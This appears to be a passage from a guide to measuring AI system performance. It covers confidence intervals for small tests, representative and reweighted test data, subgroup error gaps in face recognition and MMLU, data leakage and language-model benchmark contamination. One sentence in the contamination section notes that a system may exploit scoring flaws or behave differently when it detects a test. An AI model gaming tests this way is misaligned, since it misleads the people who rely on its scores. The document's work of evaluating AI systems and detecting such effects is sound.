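The model is "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. If *θ* is 1.39, the system has an 80% chance of answering an average item (*u* = 0) correctly, a 50% chance on an item with *u* = −1.39 and a 94% chance on one with *u* = +1.39. The analyst averages these probabilities over the population of items to get generalised accuracy. If *σ* is 2, the result is about 70%, below the 80% for an average item, because hard items lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

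Analysts can add terms to the statistical model of the scores. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) includes one for each scaffold and one for each pairing of AI model and scaffold, since some AI models work much better with certain scaffolds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) groups results by scientific paper, with a random effect for each paper that human and AI reviewers assessed.

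Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge. NIST's *New Report* summarises the results. On GPQA Diamond, the estimates of generalised accuracy were similar whichever method the analysts used, but the intervals were widest for the simple average, narrower for an average over repeated runs and narrowest for the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM).

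The GLMM also estimated the difficulty of each item. On GPQA Diamond, models found chemistry questions harder than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to what the models found hard. On BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The penguin questions varied more in difficulty, while on the fallacy questions the same model was more likely to be right on one run and wrong on the next. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the penguin score more, and adding runs would improve that of the fallacy score more.

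### Which interval for a small test?

The hospital tested its sorter on 5,000 messages, but only the 100 urgent ones count towards the miss rate. Samples this small are common in specialised tests, and statisticians disagree about how to handle them.

Miller recommends the normal approximation, which is simple and works for large benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for small ones in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* ("CLT" is the central limit theorem). If a system answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 correct, the interval extends to 105%. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

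For single scores they recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 20 correct answers out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative starts with a "prior", which describes how plausible each accuracy is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy is equally plausible at the start, the updated distribution after *S* correct answers out of *N* is Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*). For 20 out of 20, the central 95% of this distribution is almost the same as the Wilson interval.

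Researchers now largely agree on how to calculate the interval for a single score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) and Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also find the simple interval too narrow and the Wilson interval acceptable. The choice matters less as the number of test items grows. For a score of 80% on 198 items, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, and the simple interval is 74.4% to 85.6%.

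There is more disagreement about how to compare two systems. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for small paired or clustered tests, but in their main simulations they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that they used as the prior, which favours those methods. When they relaxed this match for single scores and comparisons, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. Arawjo's simulations of paired right-or-wrong results favour the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary item that only the first system gets right and one that only the second gets right. It had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and ran much faster. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that the usual bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, is overconfident on small tests.

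Suppose the sorter missed five urgent messages that the nurses caught, the nurses missed two that the sorter caught, and both missed four. The sorter's miss rate is then 9% (Wilson interval 5% to 16%) and the nurses' is 6%. The Bonett–Price interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in the sorter's favour to 9 points in the nurses'. So the test neither supports nor refutes the hospital's claim that the sorter misses no larger a share than the nurses do. If the two continued to disagree on 7% of urgent messages, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power would take about 600 urgent messages, or 30,000 messages in all. The result for patients over 75 is even less certain, with five misses out of 25 and an interval from 9% to 39%.

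*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when two systems' Bayesian intervals do not overlap. This is too strict for most purposes. Two independent scores with equal standard errors differ significantly once they are 2.8 standard errors apart, but their intervals overlap until they are 3.9 apart. The rule also ignores the precision gained by comparing both systems on the same test items.

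### The price of a wrong assumption

More elaborate models can handle more complex data, such as nested groups of results, for which Britain's AISI developed a Bayesian framework (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025, *HiBayES*). But each extra assumption can be wrong, and the interval won't necessarily get wider when it is. The basic GLMM above assumes that each item has the same difficulty for every system, and that systems differ only in overall ability. That assumption fails if one system memorised half the items during training. NIST says that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, and claims the gain in precision only for well-specified models.

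Hardy and colleagues note that Bayesian priors can produce an estimate even when the data barely connect the systems being compared, so the estimate may come mostly from the prior. A good fit also doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Qiu applied the design effect to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, using groups based on subject and difficulty. It predicted the spread fairly well, but the spread came from a changing mix of topics and levels, and the problem disappeared when Qiu held the mix constant.

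For a single score on several hundred independent items, the simple formula is good enough, and the Wilson interval takes no extra work. A GLMM is more useful when many systems have been tested on the same small benchmark, or when testers want to know why scores vary. If the GLMM and the simple formula give very different results, the record should include both and an explanation of the difference.

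### Errors that no interval includes

All these intervals estimate how much a score would vary if testers repeated the same procedure with similar items. They do not account for faults in the procedure itself. A score of 80.9% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has an interval of plus or minus 3.4 points, which does not account for faulty tasks, though OpenAI's audit implied that at least 16% of the tasks were faulty. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending instead of health could have had a tiny standard error, since the manufacturer had data on millions of patients.

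The item pool can also be unrepresentative. Generalised accuracy applies to items like those in the benchmark. The formulas treat the benchmark's items as a random sample, but many benchmark makers used whatever items were convenient. Drawing more items from the same pool doesn't correct a mismatch with the target population, though weighting can correct some mismatches.

The test protocol adds uncertainty too. NIST's draft AI 800-2, which Princeton University quotes, warns that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how the score changes with settings such as temperature and scoring method, because averaging more results under one setting won't reveal that variation. Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in agent benchmarks. On a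 scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of rankings was at least 0.935 for complete systems (a model plus its scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than 0.097, because the benchmarks covered so few scaffolds.

An interval calculated from an AI judge's raw scores also doesn't account for the judge's bias. Arawjo simulated ratings from 1 to 5 and found that tests on uncorrected judge scores were most likely to show false differences when common measures of agreement with human graders were between 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers often call this level of agreement "almost perfect", so high agreement doesn't justify skipping the correction against human grades.

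### Figures and assumptions to record

For each main result, the record should give:

- the number of items, of separate sources behind them and of runs per item;
- whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy;
- the interval and the method, including any prior, every term in a statistical model and the checks on its assumptions;
- for a comparison, the paired difference with its interval, and how many items only one system got right;
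- the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, its power, and the source of any assumed correlation or *ρ*;
- the results for each item, or a way for reviewers to see them under supervision;
- known sources of error that the interval leaves out.

The hospital's entry might read: "We ran 100 urgent messages, each from a different patient, through the sorter once. The sorter missed 9 (95% Wilson interval for messages of this kind, 5% to 16%) and the nurses missed 6. The sorter missed five that the nurses caught, and the nurses missed two that the sorter caught. The difference is 3 percentage points (Bonett–Price interval, −3 to +9). We would need about 600 urgent messages to reliably detect a difference of this size. The intervals do not account for errors in the doctors' judgements of urgency."

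## Do the test data represent the cases that matter?

Users may send a system questions that are quite unlike the items in its test. Suppose a city is testing an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing, food and child benefits. The test has 250 questions, 200 in English and 50 in other languages. The assistant gets 95% of the English questions right and 70% of the others, so its headline score is

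0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

In real use, however, half of the questions will be in other languages. With equal shares, the same assistant would score 82.5%.

### Available, suitable and representative

Free exam questions were available to the hospital but unsuitable for testing its message sorter. The city's sources have different problems. Recordings from its call centre would match residents' questions closely, but privacy rules may stop the team from using them. The archive of the city's web form is available and contains the right kind of question, but most people who filled in the form wrote in English.

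Teams should choose test data first for how well they suit the evaluation, because better sampling can't fix questions that test the wrong ability. In practice, cost often decides the choice. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares four sources of test data. Reusing an existing dataset is the quickest and cheapest option, but the dataset may contain few items from small groups, and if it is public, the model may have trained on it. Scraping websites lets a team choose sources that balance the groups, though a photographer's licence to use a picture doesn't mean the person in it has consented. Records from the system's own use match its users and conditions, but small groups may still be scarce. Collecting new data directly from people gives the team the most control but costs the most.

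### What "representative" can mean

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, apply their findings to AI. Kruskal and Mosteller found six uses of the phrase. Some writers meant it only as praise and gave no reason. Others meant a typical example, or used the phrase as shorthand for a sampling method that they described later. The remaining three uses support definite claims about a test:

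| Meaning | The city's version | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature of the population | Languages and topics have the same shares as in real use. | Average accuracy across all questions | Small groups get few questions. |
| Coverage of all kinds of case | Every language and topic gets at least 100 questions. | Accuracy for each group, including the worst served | The plain average describes no real population. |
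| Random sample, with no selective forces | A computer picks 250 of last year's questions at random. | Average accuracy, with a valid error bar | Rare cases may be missing by chance. |

If a kind of question makes up 1% of use, a random sample of 250 questions has about an 8% chance of containing none of that kind.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that nobody can show that a sample is representative without knowing the population's distribution. That is true when a team builds a sample by hand to match the population, because it has to know the proportions it is copying. A team that samples at random doesn't need to know them, provided that every element of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Hansen and Hauser set out this condition in 1945, in a passage that Langer Research quotes. The sample then provides a margin of uncertainty along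 with the estimate, as the encyclopedia article *Sample Surveys* explains.

The draw also needs a complete list of the population. The social research textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example of the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine's list of 10 million people came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, which left out many poorer voters, and the poll predicted the wrong winner. The city would make the same mistake if it drew at random from its web form submissions.

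Developers of AI datasets tend to aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 140 papers that introduced datasets at two conferences in 2021. Coverage was the aim in 61% of the papers at one conference and 84% at the other, while 14% and 31%, respectively, used the idea of a miniature of the population. About 9% at the first conference and 6% at the second called their data representative without justification. One set of questions drawn from Wikipedia was described as "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

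Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also trained models to predict Californians' incomes from census data, using either a miniature of the state or a coverage sample, which favoured unusual people. The miniature gave better predictions in California, with a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.832. But when they applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample did better in 41 of the 50 places. They studied training data, but the same choice arises with test data. A miniature of this year's users supports a claim about those users, but a coverage sample is more useful if the mix of users may change.

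### From a target population to a corrected score

The city can correct its headline score in five steps:

1. Name the target population. Here it is every question that residents will send to the assistant in its first year, in any language.
2. Describe the source of the items and how the team chose them. The city took its English questions from the web form and dropped any that staff could not understand, so the test probably contains too few confused or badly written questions.
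3. List the features that affect performance, such as language, topic, length and spelling. Caseworkers and a small pilot can suggest others.
4. Compare the share of each feature in the test with its share in the target population. The city could estimate the real shares from call-centre statistics.
5. Reweight the results, or collect more items where the test has too few.

The team weights each question by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the test. English questions get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the others get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so each question in another language counts four times as much as an English one. Multiplying the system's accuracy on each group by that group's share of the population and adding the results gives a reweighted score of 82.5%.

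The correction makes the score less precise, because it relies heavily on only 50 questions. With 70% of them right, the 95% interval extends

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 points either way, from 57% to 83%. The interval for the reweighted score is 82.5% plus or minus 6.5 points, compared with 3.5 points for the original 90%. Reducing the uncertainty for the other languages to 5 points would take about 320 questions.

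If the city could write 250 new questions, the most precise estimate of overall accuracy would come from about 80 in English and 170 in other languages, with an interval of about 4 points either way. This split differs from the population's because the group with less predictable results should get more than its share of the questions. Weighting the results then restores the real shares.

Each language's share of use is also uncertain. If other languages could make up 40% to 60% of use, the score could range from 85% to 80%, even before sampling error. Matching several features at once is even harder, because five languages, five topics and five lengths make 125 combinations, which leaves two questions for each.

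### What explains a gap between groups?

Even a large gap does not show why a system does worse for one group. If most of the questions in other languages are about housing appeals, the hardest topic, language may explain little of the assistant's 25-point gap.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways to handle such factors: keep the mix found in real use, hold the factor constant, or test a range of values for every group. The city could hold the topic constant by asking the same questions in English and Spanish. Researchers held word choice constant when they asked Black and white speakers to say the same words to speech-recognition systems. The systems made more errors for Black speakers, and the researchers could be fairly sure that this came from how the systems processed sound, not from the speakers' choice of words. But holding a factor constant can hide a problem. Poor lighting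 reduces the accuracy of face detection more for people with darker skin, and a test in good light would miss this.

Searching through many groups will also turn up gaps by chance. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level. The team should therefore record which groups it chose in advance. If it found a gap only by searching, it should check that gap on new data.

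### When reweighting cannot help

Reweighting assumes that each group's test questions resemble the rest of that group's questions. If a group is missing from the test, no weight can represent it. Suppose that 10% of the residents' questions are in Somali, the test contains none, and the assistant's reweighted score on everything else is 82.5%. The city then knows only that overall accuracy lies between 74% (if every Somali answer is wrong) and 84% (if every one is right). Similarly, SWE-bench Verified draws all its tasks from 12 Python projects, so no weighting can turn its score into an estimate for a company that writes Java.

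A group's test items may also differ from its real cases. Suppose the city's 50 questions in other languages are professional translations of English ones. Residents who write in those languages make spelling mistakes, mix languages and ask about problems that English speakers rarely have, such as which foreign documents the city accepts. Giving the translated questions 2.5 times the weight would increase the influence of unrepresentative questions. The city would need real questions from those residents.

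A team also can't reweight by a feature that nobody recorded. If accuracy depends on whether a resident is writing on a phone, but the archive doesn't record the device, the team can't detect a mismatch in phone use, let alone correct for it.

### Faces missing from the benchmarks

An unbalanced benchmark can hide high error rates for underrepresented groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of software that labels faces as male or female, examined two face benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of each. If they make up 4.4% of a test, a system can mislabel more than a third of them and add only about 1.5 points to its overall error rate.

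Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed in skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new test, or about 270 people.

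Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial systems on their test set. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test set was designed for coverage, so it supports this comparison between groups, but its overall error rate doesn't estimate the error rate among any of these companies' customers. Buolamwini and Gebru also note that the photographs have steady lighting and little variation in pose, so the results may not hold for poor photographs.

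These results are now out of date. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) found in *Actionable Auditing* that all three companies released new versions within seven months and cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Two companies not tested in the first study did much worse. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women, and Kairos's was 6.60% and 22.50%. Given the make-up of the test set, darker-skinned women accounted for roughly three quarters of the errors at each of these two companies.

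A more recent British case shows that the choice of metric and setting can also hide a gap between demographic groups. Police use Cognitec software to search about 19 million custody photographs, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) tested it for the government to measure its accuracy and its fairness between groups. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), when the right person was in the database, the software returned that person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. But in some circumstances it was also more likely to return the wrong people from certain groups.

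Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at a lower setting, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. A test that counted only successful matches would not have shown these differences.

The result also applies to a particular version of the software. NPL tested version 5.5, which the police were using, but Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the current version was 5.9. The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. ID Tech Wire reported that in 2023 NPL tested another company's software, NeoFace, and found no statistically significant differences at the settings London's police used.

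### Cultural knowledge in MMLU

Translating a benchmark into another language is not enough to make it represent that language's speakers. MMLU is a widely used set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers often report scores on translations of it. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, asked 200 annotators to check 50 questions from each subject for knowledge tied to a culture, region or dialect.

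Global MMLU reports that 28% of a sample of 2,850 MMLU questions required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and most of those questions were about the United States. African cultures accounted for 1.1%, so a developer in Kenya who wanted to give those questions more weight would have only a handful to use. The sample included the same number of questions from each subject, but MMLU has far more questions on some subjects than on others, so the share in the whole benchmark could differ from 28%.

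The ranking of 14 models also changed more on the culturally sensitive questions than on the others. Singh and colleagues compared the ranking on each set with the ranking on all 2,850 questions, and counted an average of 5.7 rank changes per language for the sensitive questions and 3.4 for the others. Some of that difference would arise even if cultural sensitivity had no effect. The other questions make up 72% of the full sample, so their ranking should be close to the full one, and the smaller set of sensitive questions gives a noisier ranking.

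The sensitive questions also differ from the others in subject. More than half come from the humanities, where models tend to do well, and models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the others. In a smaller version with equal numbers of each kind, models scored lower on the sensitive questions. The study gives good evidence of what MMLU contains, but weaker evidence that culture itself explains the changes in ranking.

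Singh and colleagues released an improved version in 42 languages and recommended reporting scores on the two kinds of question separately. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked, so a low score on an unchecked translation may be partly due to bad wording.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

A test with representative questions can still produce a wrong score if its answer key contains errors. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 of the city's 50 questions in other languages, and the assistant scored 35 out of 50 (70%) against it. The assistant's true score could be as high as 80%, if it answered all five correctly and was marked wrong, or as low as 60%, if it gave the key's wrong answer each time. The EU's rule on data quality for high-risk AI systems covers errors as well as representativeness.

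Errors like these matter most when they are more common in one group, because they can create or hide a gap between groups. Barocas and colleagues warn that if faulty measurement or discrimination has made labels wrong in unknown ways, a comparison between groups is meaningless, however carefully designed. The city could have a second caseworker who is fluent in the language check a random sample of answers from each group.

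Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two experienced caseworkers, for example, may read an ambiguous housing rule differently. If the city deletes every question on which they disagree, it removes many of the hardest cases and the test no longer represents what residents ask. If it keeps only the majority's answer, readers can't tell a two-to-one decision from a unanimous one. In Global-MMLU, at least three people reviewed each question, and the researchers applied a label if half or more of the reviewers chose it. The reviewers were unanimous on anatomy and agreed least on a subject called "moral scenarios". The record should include the individual labels, who the annotators were and the rule for combining their answers.

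### The age and history of the data

Labels can also become outdated. Singh and colleagues found that only 2.4% of the MMLU questions they checked had answers that change over time. The share would be much higher for a benefits assistant, because income limits and deadlines change regularly. If testers used last year's answer key, they would count answers with the new limits as errors. The mix of questions also changes, for instance when a large employer closes and more people ask about unemployment.

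NIST's *Measure* chapter recommends setting thresholds and alerts for representativeness, and comparing the intended users with the actual ones. The city might revise its test whenever a language's share of use moves by more than 5 percentage points, and whenever a benefit rule changes. NIST also asks whether the team collected the data in the same period that people created them; for example, a file downloaded in 2026 may contain questions from 2019.

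Data lineage is the history of a dataset from its original source through every copy, filter, translation and correction. It matters because each step can remove cases without any record of the removal. Many large face datasets, for example, began with a program that searched photographs for faces. Any face the program failed to detect never entered the dataset, so a test using that dataset would leave out the people for whom detection fails.

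Questions within one benchmark can also have different origins. Global-MMLU combines the English original with professional translations or edits in 14 languages, volunteers' work in 11 and machine translations in 16. Volunteers had to supply only 50 samples for a language to count as translated by them. An average over all 42 languages therefore mixes questions of very different quality.

For each batch of items, the city should record the source, the dates, what the team removed or changed, and how many items remained after each step. A datasheet, a standard set of questions about how a dataset was created, is a convenient place to record this.

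### Synthetic test data

Teams can also generate test items, usually with another AI model. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call synthetic data that imitate a real distribution a "copycat", but developers sometimes depart from the real distribution on purpose. For example, SynthBio, a set of invented biographies, is balanced by gender and nationality and includes rare occupations such as spy.

Synthetic questions can cover cases that are missing from the real data. A city testing an assistant for residents could generate questions from a grandparent who is raising two children and has just moved from abroad, without waiting for such a resident to write in. But synthetic questions can't show how common such a case is. They may also be tidier than real ones, so a high score on them doesn't show that the assistant understands a hurried message full of abbreviations. The city should check a sample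 of the synthetic questions against real messages and report results for synthetic and real questions separately.

The choice of generator can also favour some systems. Singh and colleagues translated MMLU with Google Translate instead of a language model partly because models tend to be biased towards text they generated. A record should therefore include the generator's name, version and instructions, and describe how people checked the output.

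### Subgroup testing and privacy

To compare groups, a team has to know who belongs to each one. The team testing the benefits assistant can tell what language a question is in, but not the person's disability or immigration status, even though the assistant could work poorly for people with a disability or a particular immigration status. Recording this information also carries risks, since a list of residents with their immigration status could harm them if it leaked or another agency obtained it.

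Barocas and colleagues treat group labels as a trade-off. A disparity can stay hidden if the test data lack them. In their example, a system that is right for all 90 people in one group and wrong for all 10 in another is 90% accurate overall. But adding labels may make the dataset itself dangerous, or others may misuse it to build systems that harm the same people. Some people may not want the evaluation to take place at all, whatever its benefits, which raises the question of who should decide.

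Guessing people's gender or ethnicity from their names or photographs is unreliable, and it can be wrong to assign people to categories they haven't chosen. Asking people directly is more accurate and allows for consent and payment. Facebook, for example, released a set of videos of paid actors who stated their own age and gender. But this approach is expensive, and it puts a greater burden on members of groups that are already at a disadvantage.

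The city could recruit paid volunteers and ask them to describe themselves. It could store their answers separately from their names and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. Volunteers are not a random sample, so this test would be better at finding serious failures than at estimating how often they occur. If the city decides that even this is too risky for some groups, such as undocumented residents, it should record that it did not test the assistant for them and explain why. Otherwise, readers may assume that the city looked for a gap and found none.

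## Can a system score well without the ability being tested?

Even with representative questions and a correct answer key, a score can be too high if the system gets its answers in a way that won't work in real use. In predictive models, the usual cause is leakage, which means that training or prediction uses information that would not be available in real use. In language models, a common cause is contamination, which means that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. A system may also pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or behave differently when it detects a test.

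### Leakage in predictive models

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect a disease from brain scans, and has ten scans of each patient. If the team picks the test scans at random, nearly every patient in the test set will also be in the training set. The model can then score well by recognising patients instead of the disease, which won't help it diagnose new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort such errors into eight types:

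| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | A team reports accuracy on the data it used for training. |
| Preprocessing before the split | A team copies rare cases to balance the data, then splits it, so copies end up on both sides. |
| Feature selection before the split | A team uses all its patients, including the test patients, to pick the ten most predictive measurements. |
| Duplicates | The same record is in both the training set and the test set. |
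| Illegitimate features | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. |
| Temporal leakage | A model that forecasts wars learns from years after the ones in its test. |
| Dependence between training and test data | Both sets contain scans of the same patient. |
| Biased test sample | A test of autism detection leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. |

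The last type overlaps with unrepresentative data, and earlier writers did not call it leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it inflates scores in much the same way.

"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" lists 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. It describes this total as a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read only the papers and not the code. By May 2024, the running list on its Princeton University web page had 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show how common leakage is, because the papers weren't a random sample. The share of papers with leakage varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research.

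Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil war, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Of the 12 papers that used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data, four had errors, and these were the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. One team filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one used features that stood in for the outcome.

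After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers alone.

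### Which kinds of leakage matter most?

In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 pairs of tests on eight datasets. Both tests in a pair used the same model and split, but only one had leakage. Choosing features before the split raised AUC by an average of 0.019, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data raised it by 0.015. The largest increase, 0.024, came from replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated before the split. Rescaling the data or filling missing values with medians before the split made almost no difference.

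*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern across 2,047 datasets. Rescaling and similar steps changed AUC by no more than 0.005, although textbooks warn about them most. Trying several models and reporting the one that did best on the test data added 0.040. Picking the best of ten random seeds added 0.045, but this effect disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows.

The harmless steps in these experiments didn't use the outcomes. This doesn't mean that every method of filling in missing values is harmless, because a method that uses the outcome to guess a missing value can add information about the answer to the data.

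The effects can be much larger when the same people are in both the training and test data. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) reviewed 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity and found leakage in about 65% of them. The median of the highest reported accuracies was 97% in papers with leakage and 86% in those without.

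Those papers differ in other ways too, so Racz and Csukly ran the same methods with and without leakage on three public datasets. Researchers usually cut each recording into segments a few seconds long. On a dataset of 28 people, one method scored 97.5% when they split the segments at random between the training and test sets, but 64.7% when they kept all of each person's segments in the same set.

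The review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes a similar fall, from 94% to 66%, and found that only 2 of 44 studies met all its criteria for credible results. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* is more encouraging, rating 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage. But its reviewers relied on each paper's description of its data handling, and the civil war errors could not be detected from descriptions of that kind.

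### How test questions reach a language model

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes four ways benchmark material can enter the training data. The web text may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and lessons that discuss its questions. Later training on sample questions and answers may include similar items, and some developers may add test items on purpose to raise their scores. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks don't stay uncontaminated for long, because people quickly copy them into other datasets and discussion forums.

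Contamination is a problem if the city's benefits assistant has learned the answer to one test question but can't handle a neighbour's slightly different case. Knowing the subject, such as housing rules it may have learned from the city's website, is not contamination, because the assistant will still know them when residents use it.

Finding a test item in the training data also doesn't show how much the item raised the score. To measure that, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as clean ones, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

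*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports a different result. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each and assigned the right answers privately, so no model could work them out. One version of each model then learned the answers to half the tasks, and a second version learned the answers to the other half. Models scored about 25% on tasks they had not seen, as expected from guessing, and 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher on tasks they had seen. When the tasks were reworded, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points.

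The two results are probably compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had at most 344 million parameters and had to reproduce a memorised solution word by word, so a change of wording could make them fail. Singh's models were at least 20 times larger and only had to match each task to its memorised answer. A score that holds up after rewording is therefore weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test data. Singh's figures also depend on how strongly the extra training affected the models, so they can't be used as a standard correction for other benchmarks.

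### Searching for contamination

The most direct way to check whether test items were in the training data is an overlap search, which looks there for long runs of words from the test. Usually only the developer has the training data. The search also misses paraphrases and translations, and a match doesn't show that training on the item changed the model's answers.

Outsiders can look for test items in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a check on four base models, which are language models before the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit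 for leaked items:

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Original average | Average without credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the HumanEval programming problems, which it could hardly have done by reasoning. But the adjusted averages can differ from a model's true ability. They are too low if the model could have solved some leaked items anyway, and too high if it had memorised others without writing them out. The check can also flag items that a model has not memorised. It flagged between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande for all four models, but that benchmark is built from pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model can sometimes produce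 one sentence from the other.

Other detectors use statistical signs, such as unusual confidence on items the model has seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten of them on models they had contaminated. At first, several could distinguish seen items from unseen ones fairly well. After the researchers trained the models further on clean data, every detector got worse, but the models kept much of their advantage. One model averaged 45.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a version that had never seen the test items. When the contamination came at the end of training, most detectors did little better than chance. A negative result from such a detector is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean.

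### New questions and cutoff dates

Testers can also write new items of the same kind and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does this with altered versions of 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. But the scores may have fallen because the altered tasks are harder. To rule that out, testers need a comparison that contamination cannot affect, such as the scores of skilled people who have seen neither set.

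The same difficulty applies to a case Roth cites, in which researchers built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet and every model's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Roth attributes the drop to years of reusing the old test set, but slightly harder images in the new set would also explain why accuracy fell for every model.

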